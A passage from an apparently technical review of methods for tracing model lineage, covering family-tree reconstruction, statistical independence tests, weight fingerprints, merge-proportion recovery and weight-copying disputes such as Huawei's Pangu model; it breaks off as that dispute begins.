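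Upload times help to distinguish chains from sweeps. In a chain, the models with the closest weights are also the closest in upload time, but in a sweep there is little connection between the two. The algorithm therefore calculates the correlation between weight distance and time gap among a model's neighbours. If the correlation is high, the algorithm treats the pattern as a chain and chooses the nearest older model as the parent. If it is low, the algorithm chooses the oldest of the near neighbours. When the neighbours' distances differ widely, the algorithm skips this check and chooses the nearest older model.

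In the sweep example, choosing the oldest near neighbour would correctly make B a child of P, but the same rule would incorrectly make C a child of P too. The result therefore depends on whether the algorithm misclassifies C as part of the sweep.

Comparing every weight of every pair of models would be slow, so Horwitz and colleagues compare only 100 randomly chosen neurons per model. They report that this leaves the accuracy nearly unchanged. The sampling works only because related models keep their neurons in the same order, so the same 100 positions hold corresponding neurons in each. Once the distances are computed, the algorithm can chart thousands of models in seconds, and it can add a new model to an existing atlas without starting again.

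The table gives the percentage of correct links, first for each method and then for the atlas algorithm with one rule removed:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One popular parent for all | 15.03 | 25.00 | 36.75 |
| MoTHer | 32.81 | 19.32 | 50.51 |
| Atlas algorithm | 78.87 | 80.44 | 85.10 |
| Without the quantization rule | 70.57 | 36.59 | 84.85 |
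| Without the duplicate rule | 67.85 | 75.28 | 88.76 |
| Without the upload-time rule | 75.47 | 80.13 | 80.86 |
| Without chains and sweeps | 75.09 | 76.03 | 71.72 |
| Without several parents | 76.95 | 76.61 | 84.85 |

Removing the quantization rule lowers accuracy by 44 points for Llama but hardly changes it for Stable Diffusion, which fits the scarcity of quantized copies among image generators. Removing the duplicate rule raises accuracy for Stable Diffusion from 85.10% to 88.76%, so Horwitz and colleagues' claim that every rule contributes to the final accuracy isn't quite true.

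The comparison with MoTHer is somewhat unfair, because the atlas algorithm also uses upload times and copies the parents of merged models from the documentation. An auditor with only a folder of weights couldn't run it as designed, though the loss in accuracy might be modest. Removing the upload-time rule lowered the score by 0.3 to 4.2 points, and removing several parents lowered it by at most 3.8, although the rule that separates chains from sweeps also depends on dates.

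These percentages may also not hold for the whole hub. The correct answers came from `base_model` tags, so the test covers only families that people have documented, and some of the tags may be wrong. To limit downloads, Horwitz and colleagues also kept at most three of each parent's children that had no children of their own, which removed most of the models in families where one parent has thousands of fine-tunes. It's hard to tell whether the full families would be easier or harder to reconstruct, because they have many more near-identical siblings to confuse but also many more models whose parent is the root.

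Undocumented merges remain the weakest point. MoTHer allows only one parent per model. In a small experiment, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of base models, fine-tuned the results, and identified both parents every time by cosine similarity, but they had only three candidates to choose from. Given a list of possible parents, Bin Adil and Aamir also estimate how much each one contributed to a merge.

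### Direction from a third relative

Upload dates don't always show which of two related models is the parent. The oldest models on Hugging Face all share one date, and a parent that was deleted and re-uploaded has a later date than its children. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction from weights alone, using a third model from the same family, called a witness.

A parent's children usually lie in unrelated directions from it. But a child's parent and sibling lie in roughly the same direction from the child, because moving towards either one reverses the changes that produced the child. In the original example, with A and B at right angles, suppose an auditor knows that P and A are parent and child but not which is which, and uses B as the witness. The cosine similarity between the directions from P to A and B is 0, while that between the directions from A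 to P and B is 0.71. The method picks the model with the lower figure as the parent, so it correctly chooses P.

Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families, using Hugging Face's records to identify parent and child. With one witness per decision, the method gave the right direction in 95.3% of cases, compared with 74.4% for MoTHer's kurtosis score on the same models. Averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%.

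They also tried to find the root of each family. A version of their method that compares only the strongest components of each weight difference found all 16 roots, whereas MoTHer found three. Choosing the model with the smallest average distance to the others found 13. Since this simple use of distance works fairly well, MoTHer's main weakness on language models is probably its use of kurtosis. The steady fall in kurtosis that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen saw in their own vision models seems much less dependable in models that other people trained and uploaded.

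The witness method shares a weakness with nearest-neighbour linking. Li and colleagues prove that, for two children whose weight differences are equally long, it fails when the correlation between those differences exceeds 0.5. In the sweep example, the cosine between the differences is 0.9 when measured from P and 0.22 when measured from A, so the method would name A as the parent. Such high correlations seem uncommon among models from different developers, since the typical correlation in the 16 families was close to zero. But nearly half of the errors (34 of 73) came from a single family, SmolLM2-135M.

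The method can also fail when the witness is a grandchild. If C is the witness for P and A, the cosine is 0.89 from P and 0 from A, so the method wrongly identifies A as the parent of P. This mistake can't be detected from the geometry, because A does lie between P and C. Li and colleagues mostly tested models made directly from a base model, and they acknowledge that they haven't validated the method on complex family trees. For chains, they use a different rule that starts from a known base model. This rule correctly ordered the checkpoints in all five three-step chains they trained.

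The method is worse at telling whether two models are parent and child. When Li and colleagues used it to separate parent–child pairs from siblings, its accuracy averaged 82.4% across the two kinds of pair, and it needed a threshold learned from other families. It is therefore better suited to showing which model is the parent in a known pair than to building a tree from scratch.

### Telling a parent from a grandparent

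Sometimes it matters how many generations separate two models. For example, a developer might claim that a successful model was made directly from theirs when the two are only distant relatives. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a score for pairs of models, which drops with each generation between them.

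One method uses both weights and behaviour to test whether a child model descends from its claimed parent. It subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and adds the result to the weights the parent had before its own training. This produces an artificial third model, which is supposed to contain whatever the child lost or altered during fine-tuning. If the claim of descent is true, the child and the artificial model together should account for the parent's knowledge.

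To check this, Shang and colleagues run probes through all three models. They train a small neural network on known pairs to turn each model's responses into a list of numbers and to combine the child's list with the artificial model's. The score is the cosine similarity between the combined list and the parent's list.

For ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the scores separated the generations clearly:

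| Relationship to the child | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0 to 0.20 |

Shang and colleagues also tested language models from Hugging Face. The method recognised 97% of true relatives in the Llama-3.1-8B family and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated pairs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 99% and 1%. The method was nearly as good at distinguishing parent–child pairs from all other pairs, including grandparent–grandchild pairs. In the Llama family, a parent–child pair would score higher than a randomly chosen pair of any other kind 97.7% of the time. This figure was 99.0% for Stable Diffusion 2, 99.9% for ResNet-18 and 95.2% for MobileNet-V2, another image classifier.

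The method requires labelled pairs to train on, probes that resemble the parent's training data, and the parent's starting weights. Developers rarely publish the starting weights of a base model, so in the Llama tests Shang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B itself as the starting point and treated its fine-tunes as the parents. They collected only 27 derived models for that family, so the 97% figure is less certain than it looks.

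They also offer a proof that only a true descendant can pass the test, but it isn't convincing, and the experiments are better evidence. The proof assumes that the difference between two unrelated models can't behave like a change made by fine-tuning, which is most of what it needs to prove.

### Family trees without weights

Some models are available only through a paid service that keeps their weights private, but an auditor can still compare their outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows methods that biologists use to build evolutionary trees. It measures how similar the models' outputs are, then applies neighbour joining, which repeatedly pairs the two closest relatives and places a hypothetical ancestor above them.

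Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, criticise PhyloLM for comparing only the first four characters of two models' outputs when the models divide text into different tokens, because those characters may reveal little about the meaning of a whole answer. LLM DNA instead asks each model 600 questions from six public tests, uses another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compresses the results into one short list per model. The resulting tree of 305 language models broadly follows their release dates and the field's shift from one main architecture to another.

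PhyloLM's trees can include models of any architecture, which weight comparisons can't. But PhyloLM uses biologists' methods, which suit species better than models. The ancestors of living species are usually extinct, so biologists put every species in their data at the tip of a branch. A model hub often contains both a parent model and its children, yet PhyloLM would put P, A, B and C all at the tips, with no arrows and no root. Its tree can suggest that models are related, but not which was adapted from which.

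In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) also infer which models are parents and which are their children. Their method uses the probability a model assigns to a given text, which some services provide, and doesn't require the model's weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and models fine-tuned from it largely keep this increase. The examples to which a model assigns unusually high probabilities are therefore a partial record of its ancestors' training.

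Suppose the developers of the four example models trained A on maths, B on summaries, and C, which already had A's maths training, on translation. Suppose also that each round of training raises the relevant score by 1 and leaves the others alone. To find C's parent, compare its scores with those of each candidate:

| Candidate | Change in maths | Change in summaries | Change in translation | Result |
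|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the true parent | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| P, the grandparent | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| B, the parent's sibling | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Going from the true parent to its child, exactly one score rises and the others stay the same. From a grandparent, two scores rise, and from a model on a more distant branch, some rise and others fall. The result in the last column is the largest rise minus either the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is greater. In the wrong direction, from C to A, it would be −1. The TRACE-Edge method calculates this result for every ordered pair, then uses the same algorithm as MoTHer to find the tree with the highest total. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

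Ogawa and colleagues trained 25 small families of language models, each with seven or nine members, and told each method which model was the root. The table gives the average share of models matched with the right parent. The probes were either the actual training examples or new examples of the same kind:

| Method | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
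| Linking models with similar outputs | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Making every model a child of the root | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Both versions clearly beat a tree based on similar outputs when they use the training examples, but most of the advantage disappears with new examples, because the method mainly detects whether a model has seen particular texts, not whether it is good at a task. For the families based on Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge did worse with new examples than making every model a child of the root. An outside auditor will seldom have the training examples, so the results with new examples are more realistic.

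The method also assumes that the auditor knows every task involved and that no model is missing from the family. Neither assumption is likely to hold on a public hub, where parent models disappear and many model cards are almost empty. The method is more practical for a company that has hired someone to fine-tune a model and wants to check the result, since the company can supply the training examples itself.

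When weights are available, they are much better evidence of which models are connected. Ogawa and colleagues also linked the models in their test families by weight distance. This found every connection in every tree, but not which model in each connected pair was the parent.

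## Testing whether one model was derived from another

Often an auditor has only two models and needs to know whether one was derived from the other. For example, a developer may claim to have trained a model from scratch, while a competitor suspects that it started from the competitor's weights. Family-tree algorithms are poorly suited to this case because they tend to place every model they receive somewhere in a tree. The auditor needs a test that can also conclude that the two models are unrelated.

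The auditor starts by assuming that the developers trained the two models independently. This is the null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence would have to rule out. The auditor then measures how similar the weights are and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that independently trained models would be at least that similar. A very small p-value is strong evidence against independence.

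To interpret a similarity score, an auditor needs to know the background distribution, which is the range of scores between models known to be unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between the language model Mistral-7B and a compressed copy of it, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. The cosine similarity between two long lists of unrelated numbers is almost always close to 0, so even a score of 0.1 would need explaining. On another popular measure, described below, unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7, so a score of 0.6 is no evidence that one model was derived from another.

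The background should include difficult cases, such as independently trained models with the same architecture, training data or developer. Otherwise the auditor may conclude that one model was derived from another when the two were only built in similar ways.

### Independence tests

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get an exact p-value without collecting any unrelated models. The method relies on the fact that shuffling a layer's neurons doesn't change what a model does.

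Training doesn't favour any particular order of neurons. If a developer had started from the same random numbers with the neurons shuffled, training would have produced the same model with its neurons shuffled in the same way. Every shuffled copy of model A was therefore exactly as likely to come out of training as A itself. If model B is independent of A, there is no reason for B to be closer to A than to the shuffled copies. The test works like this:

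1. Make 99 copies of A, each with its neurons in a random order.
2. Measure how similar B is to A and to each copy.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A is, add one, and divide by 100.

If A is more similar to B than any of the 99 copies is, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that independent models would produce this result only one time in 100. This holds for any training data and any measure of similarity. A bad measure makes the test more likely to miss models that are related, but it doesn't produce extra false alarms.

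The guarantee requires that A's random starting weights and training procedure treat all the neurons in a layer alike. Standard methods do this, but a procedure that set each neuron's learning rate according to its position would not. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, requires a more general version of the proof, though developers of language models rarely use dropout now.

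The test assumes nothing about how B's developer trained it, so people can test a suspect model against their own without trusting that developer. But both models must have the same architecture, and shuffling B's neurons after fine-tuning will usually defeat the test.

With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each neuron in A with a neuron in B to maximize total similarity, then correlates the paired neurons' positions. In related models, neurons usually pair with those in the same position, while in independent models the pairing is random. A standard formula turns each layer's correlation into a p-value, and another combines the p-values from all the layers.

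Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the related pairs, the faster version gave p-values below 10<sup>−307</sup>, too small for the software to represent. The related pairs included some with Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, is not independent of Llama 2 70B.

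Some earlier researchers concluded that the distance between two models' weights was unreliable evidence, because some related models are farther apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues found that distance worked well once they compared it with the distances to shuffled copies.

### A version that tolerates shuffling

Zhu and colleagues also designed a test that works even if someone has reordered a model's neurons. In most recent language models, each layer has a block in which every neuron has two rows of weights, one in a "gate" matrix and one in an "up" matrix. Anyone who reorders the neurons has to move both rows together. The test runs some text through both models, pairs the neurons of one with those of the other using only the gate outputs, and then pairs them again using only the up outputs. The two pairings mostly agree if the models are related, but agree only by chance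 if the models are independent.

This version of the test has not been proven to produce valid p-values, but its results behave like them. On the 141 independent pairs, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The researchers also trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. At four points during training, the test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Four independent tests would produce a value as low as 0.03 about one time in ten, so these results show no sign that shared data causes false alarms, although they come from only one pair of models.

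Researchers can also run the test on individual layers. Meta says it made Llama-3.2-3B by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers of the larger model it probably kept. Meta also cut each block from 14,336 neurons to 8,192, choosing neurons from throughout the original block rather than just the first 8,192.

None of these tests can distinguish a parent model from a sibling. A tiny p-value shows that two models share some weights or an ancestor, but an auditor needs other evidence, such as dates or the witness method, to determine which came first.

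### Fingerprints based on direction and spread

A fingerprint is a short summary of a model's existing weights or behaviour that helps people recognise related models. Most weight fingerprints don't have an exact p-value, so they need a background distribution.

In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the first fingerprints for large language models. They report that once a base model's training has converged, fine-tuning, further general training, and training on human preferences hardly change the direction of its weights, treated as one long vector. The simplest version of the method therefore measures the cosine similarity between two models' weights. To handle reordering, the method can also compare products of certain weight matrices, but Zhu and colleagues found other ways to rearrange a model that defeat it.

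Very long training can also lower the cosine score. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.999 between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, an ordinary fine-tune, but only 0.505 between Llama 2 7B and Llemma, which was trained for much longer. Unrelated models scored about zero, so 0.505 is still good evidence of a relationship.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) use much less information in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output, which control how the model combines information from different words. Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the numbers in each matrix. This gives a curve for each of the four types, with one point per layer, and the score is the correlation between two models' curves.

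Suppose the query matrices in a four-layer model have spreads of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, and those in another model have spreads twice as large: 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08. The correlation is 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale. Reordering neurons doesn't change the spreads, so it doesn't affect the correlation. If one model has more layers, the method stretches the shorter curve of spreads to match the longer one.

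The curves stayed similar after fine-tuning in several known cases, including Nvidia's version of Llama-3.1-70B. They also stayed similar when Qwen turned a small model into a mixture of experts, a design with many alternative blocks, only a few of which run for each word. Developers call this conversion upcycling.

But unrelated models can also score high. Among twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs of Qwen models scored between 0.4 and 0.9. This is probably because each curve has only a few dozen points and models often share broad trends from the first layer to the last. The paper gives no error rate, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated pairs exceed 0.9. This mattered in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, where the score was the main evidence.

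### Singular values

The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping its rows changes the order of the weights but not the singular values.

Wang and colleagues calculate singular values for products of attention matrices. A model uses its query and key matrices together, so someone could double every number in the query matrix and halve every number in the key matrix without changing the model's behaviour. This changes both matrices but not their product. More complicated changes also preserve the product, as long as the change to one matrix undoes the change to the other. The value and output matrices form a similar pair.

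For each layer, the method calculates the singular values of both products, keeps the largest ones, and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. It then measures the average squared difference between these values for every pair of layers, one from each model. Finally, it matches the layers in order so that the total of the differences and the penalties for skipped layers is as small as possible. Allowing skips lets it compare models of different depths.

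The table shows some of the scores for Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with | Relationship | Cosine of weights | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tune | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma-7B | Descendant with much more training | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Llama 2 7B, reordered | Same model | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Cut-down version | 0 | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrelated | 0 | 0 |
| OPT-6.7B | Unrelated | 0 | 0.503 |

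Singular values clearly do better on models that someone has reordered or cut down. The score for OPT, an older Meta model, shows that the background score can vary a lot between unrelated models.

The method had an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 pairs. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a method finds with the share of its matches that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A simpler version that compares only the average singular value in each layer scored 0.973. Both scores are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best result on the same 55 pairs.

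### Matching the matrices first

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) undoes any reordering before comparing the weights. It addresses the trouble that HuRef, an earlier method, has with long training. Boyi Zeng led the work on both.

The method starts with each model's embedding table, which has a row for each token and a column for each dimension of the vector that passes between layers. It compares the two models' columns using the tokens that both models share, and pairs the columns to make the total similarity as high as possible. It also records which columns have flipped signs. It then applies the same reordering and sign changes to the query and key matrices in every layer.

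These matrices might still differ by a rotation that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. AWM therefore compares them with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which rotations don't affect. In simplified form, CKA takes each pair of rows in a matrix, multiplies their matching entries and adds the products. It then checks whether the other matrix gives the same pattern of results. For example, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 0, 1 and 1. Rotating every row by 90 degrees produces (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), which give the same results.

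Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related models included fine-tunes, cut-down models, upcycled models, models extended to handle images, and one with 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. AWM scored every related pair higher than every unrelated one. On the same pairs, HuRef ranks a random related pair above a random unrelated one 95.7% of the time. Each AWM comparison takes under 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Of the fingerprints covered here that use only weights, AWM has the most convincing test results for showing simply whether one model descends from another.

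### Degrees of relatedness

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) wanted a score that also recognises looser relationships. They sorted over 110 pairs of models into three groups: independent models, models from the same series but of different sizes (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), and models with a shared base.

Their first score, Trace, squares a matrix's singular values, adds them up and takes the square root. It does this for seven types of matrix in every layer and correlates the resulting curves, much as Yoon and colleagues do. The result for each matrix equals the square root of the sum of its squared weights. When the weights average about zero, this is roughly their standard deviation times a constant. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the two scores should be almost identical on attention matrices. Any advantage of Trace probably comes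 from the other three types of matrix, which Yoon and colleagues left out of their main score.

Trace separated the three groups better than the older fingerprints. AWM did worse than random guessing at telling same-series pairs from independent ones, which Chen and colleagues count as a failure. But an auditor who wants to know about descent should prefer AWM's behaviour, because developers usually train each size in a series from its own random starting weights. Those models are independent in Zhu and colleagues' sense and should get low scores. A middling Trace score may only mean that two models share a training recipe. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, for instance, averaged 0.479, between the averages for independent and same-series pairs.

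Their second score, subspace alignment, is for models already known to share a base. It takes the 256 directions that each matrix stretches most and measures how far they have turned, concentrating on the layers and directions that changed most. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of the Alpaca dataset, its alignment with the original was 0.976. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset lowered this to 0.889, and Meta's own instruction-following version scored 0.814. Every other method gave at least 0.997 in all three cases. Subspace alignment is therefore a good measure of how much a descendant has changed. It is a bad test of whether a model is a descendant, because the official instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208.

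### modelDNA, a complete system

Most of these methods exist only as research code. In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, a free program that takes the name of a Hugging Face model and compares the model with a library of 37 base models. It runs on a laptop, takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights, and reads 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB.

The program samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each large matrix, or about 524,000 weights per matrix. A typical model of this size has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, so the samples come to about 235 MB at two bytes per weight. The positions of the blocks depend only on the matrix's role, layer number and size, so samples from any two models with the same shape line up entry by entry. The program then reduces the samples to a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB.

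Each fingerprint contains four signals:

| Signal | What the program compares | Changes it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Standard deviation of the weights in each layer | Fine-tuning and further general training |
| Small vectors | Scale factors and offsets, which are short lists of numbers outside the matrices | Heavy training |
| Direction | Cosine similarity of the sampled weights | Fine-tuning |
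| Singular values | The 32 largest in a sample of layers | Reordering and rotation |

A simple statistical model combines the four signals into a probability. If a signal is missing, perhaps because the matrices have different shapes, the program substitutes that signal's average for unrelated pairs, so missing evidence doesn't count toward a match.

The program can return eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage (for more heavily altered descendants), likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, and insufficient evidence. A match needs a probability of at least 0.90. The program labels a pair unresolved if the probability is between 0.50 and 0.90, or if two candidates from one family are within 0.03 of each other. Bin Adil and Aamir set these rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative. For the same reason, the program shows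 the background distribution beside each score and describes the weights only as "statistically consistent" with descent.

### How accurate modelDNA is

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on models whose developers confirm the parent in their documentation, rather than relying on `base_model` tags, which the program is meant to check. They compared each of 13 models with eight possible parents. The program ranked the true parent first all 13 times, with probabilities of 0.943 or more. They also scored 107 unrelated pairs, and none reached 0.90.

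These results are encouraging, but the test is small. With 95% confidence, it rules out only false-match rates above roughly 2.8%. At that rate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false matches in 107 pairs (0.972^107 ≈ 0.05). Even this bound assumes that the pairs are independent, but the same few models appear in many of them. By the same calculation, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%.

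An error rate of 2.8% would be serious in practice, because a scan makes many comparisons. If the program could compare a model with all 37 base models, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly match the model to at least one about 65% of the time. The real rate is probably far lower, since the highest-scoring unrelated pair reached only 0.660. But that score contradicts the paper's statement that no scores fell between 0.50 and 0.90, and the program's rules would put the pair in the unresolved band.

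The verdicts were less accurate than the rankings. The program labelled the fine-tune Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b a quantized copy because its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent's. It also gave "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers stacked layers from a 32-layer model to make a 48-layer one. The program reported that the layer counts differed, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe this as an honest result. "Insufficient evidence" would have been a better label, since a user could easily read "no match" as "unrelated".

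### Recovering the proportions of a merge

An auditor may want to know the recipe for a model made by mixing others. Bin Adil and Aamir found that modelDNA's samples are enough to recover the recipe.

Suppose a merge combines a base model and two of its fine-tunes. Write *y* for the merged model's weights, *x*₀ for the base's, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the fine-tunes'. The merge is a weighted average:

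*y* = *a*₀*x*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂, where *a*₀ + *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 1

Because the proportions add up to one, *a*₀ equals 1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂. Substituting this and moving *x*₀ to the left gives:

*y* − *x*₀ = *a*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *a*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀)

So the merged model's weight difference is a mixture of the fine-tunes' weight differences. The program uses least squares to find the values of *a*₁ and *a*₂ that minimize the total squared error. It can use samples instead of the full weights because it samples every model at the same positions, and the equation holds at each position separately.

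The 2 by 2 matrices from the first section show how this works. The parent's weights were (0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.30), and averaging the fine-tune and the LoRA child gave (0.515, −0.19, 0.11, 0.345). Subtracting the parent's weights from each model gives:

| Model | Weight difference |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune | (0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.03) |
| LoRA child | (0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.06) |
| Merge | (0.015, 0.01, 0.01, 0.045) |

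Least squares gives *a*₁ = 0.5 and *a*₂ = 0.5, with no error left over, so the base's own share is zero.

Working with weight differences helps because the models themselves are so alike. In this example, the cosine similarity between any two of the three original models is above 0.99, but between the two weight differences it is 0.64. Between the weight differences of real fine-tunes from separate developers, it is usually close to zero, which makes their contributions easy to tell apart. Dropping the sum-to-one rule adds only one unknown, the overall scale, which the data determine very precisely. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore seem to overstate the rule's importance when they call it "the whole trick" and write that the fit produces noise without it.

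Some merging methods don't take a plain average. Slerp moves along an arc between two models instead of a straight line, but the models are usually so close that the two paths barely differ. DARE randomly discards some of each fine-tune's changes and enlarges the rest, which adds noise but, on average, doesn't change each fine-tune's share of the merge.

The program also checks whether a model is a merge at all by measuring how much smaller the error is for the best mixture of parents than for the best single parent. The reduction is close to 100% for an exact merge and about 40% for a merge that someone later fine-tuned. It is about 25% even for an ordinary fine-tune, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit slightly. The program therefore requires a reduction of at least 30%, which is only slightly above the figure for an ordinary fine-tune.

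Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on three models with known histories:

- NeuralPipe-7B is a slerp merge of two fine-tunes, with proportions that vary from layer to layer. The recovered proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the other large matrices. The mixture reduced the error by 78%, so the program correctly called the model a merge.
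- Monarch-7B is a merge of three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the error fell by only 22%, partly because of the noise from DARE, so the program called the result ambiguous.
- AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. Given Monarch and two decoys, the program put the whole weight on Monarch and reported a single parent.

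The answer depends on having the right list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list and included its ancestors, the program assigned one of them a proportion of 0.44. It didn't call the model a merge, but someone who looked only at the proportions might have. The method also can't handle merges that change the number of layers.

### Comparing activations and outputs

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces. REEF, a method from 2024, measures the similarity of these activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA). This still requires access to the weights, and it takes more computing power than comparing the weights directly. Other methods need only the models' outputs.

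Wang and colleagues tested both approaches. The output method in this table compares the probabilities that models assign to possible next tokens:

| Pair | Related? | REEF | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llemma-7B | Yes | 0.998 | 0.840 |
| Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.251 | 0.997 |
| Mistral-7B and OpenHermes-2.5 | Yes | 0.895 | 0.993 |
| Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-6B | No | 0.830 | 0.207 |

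REEF easily recognises Llemma as a derived model, despite its long extra training. But unrelated models also score very high when compared with Mistral, and a real fine-tune scores only 0.065 higher than an unrelated model. On Zeng and colleagues' 150 pairs, REEF ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 77.8% of the time. The output method gave one of its highest scores to an unrelated pair. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem when they compared next-token probabilities and found that CodeLlama was farther from its parent, Llama 2, than two independent models were from each other.

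A few shared mistakes are weak evidence that one model was copied from another, because unrelated models can also behave alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, note that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict.

According to Ogawa and colleagues, Model Provenance Testing measures how often two models predict the same next token, then compares the result with the scores of control models known to be unrelated to the suspected parent. This is a sensible design, but the result depends on the choice of controls. If the suspect is a coding model and the controls are general chatbots, ordinary similarities between coding models could be mistaken for evidence of descent. PhyloLM's family trees don't include such a comparison, so they can't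 settle a claim about a particular pair of models.

### Why distillation leaves no trace in the weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn to give very similar answers, but if it starts from new random weights, its neurons end up in their own order and its individual weights don't correspond to the teacher's. The teacher affects the student only through the training examples, as any other source of text would. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the two as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect the connection.

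Many student models start from an existing model's weights. For instance, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning a Qwen model on answers from its own R1 model. A weight comparison would reveal the Qwen ancestor but not the influence of R1. Zhu and colleagues' test easily linked distilgpt2 to its teacher, GPT-2, presumably because distilgpt2's developers had started it with some of GPT-2's layers.

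Zhu and colleagues replaced single layers of Vicuna with new, randomly initialised ones and trained each to reproduce the old layer's output. Their test for reordered models still detected the relationship to the original model, even when they applied it only to the replaced layer. A developer who has only a model's answers can't copy it this way, because the answers don't include each layer's output.

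An auditor who suspects distillation has to rely on the models' behaviour or on records of how the developer trained the suspect model. Even very similar answers wouldn't prove that one model was distilled from the other, because both might have learned from a third.

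## Weight comparisons in three public disputes

In July 2025 and January 2026, critics accused Huawei, Upstage and Naver of using weights from another company's model. Each accusation rested mainly on a similarity score: 0.927 for Huawei, up to 0.99 for Upstage, and 0.9951 for Naver. Naver's score was nearly conclusive, but Upstage's was almost no evidence of copying, because Upstage's accuser had compared a part of the model on which even unrelated models score about 0.99.

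### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

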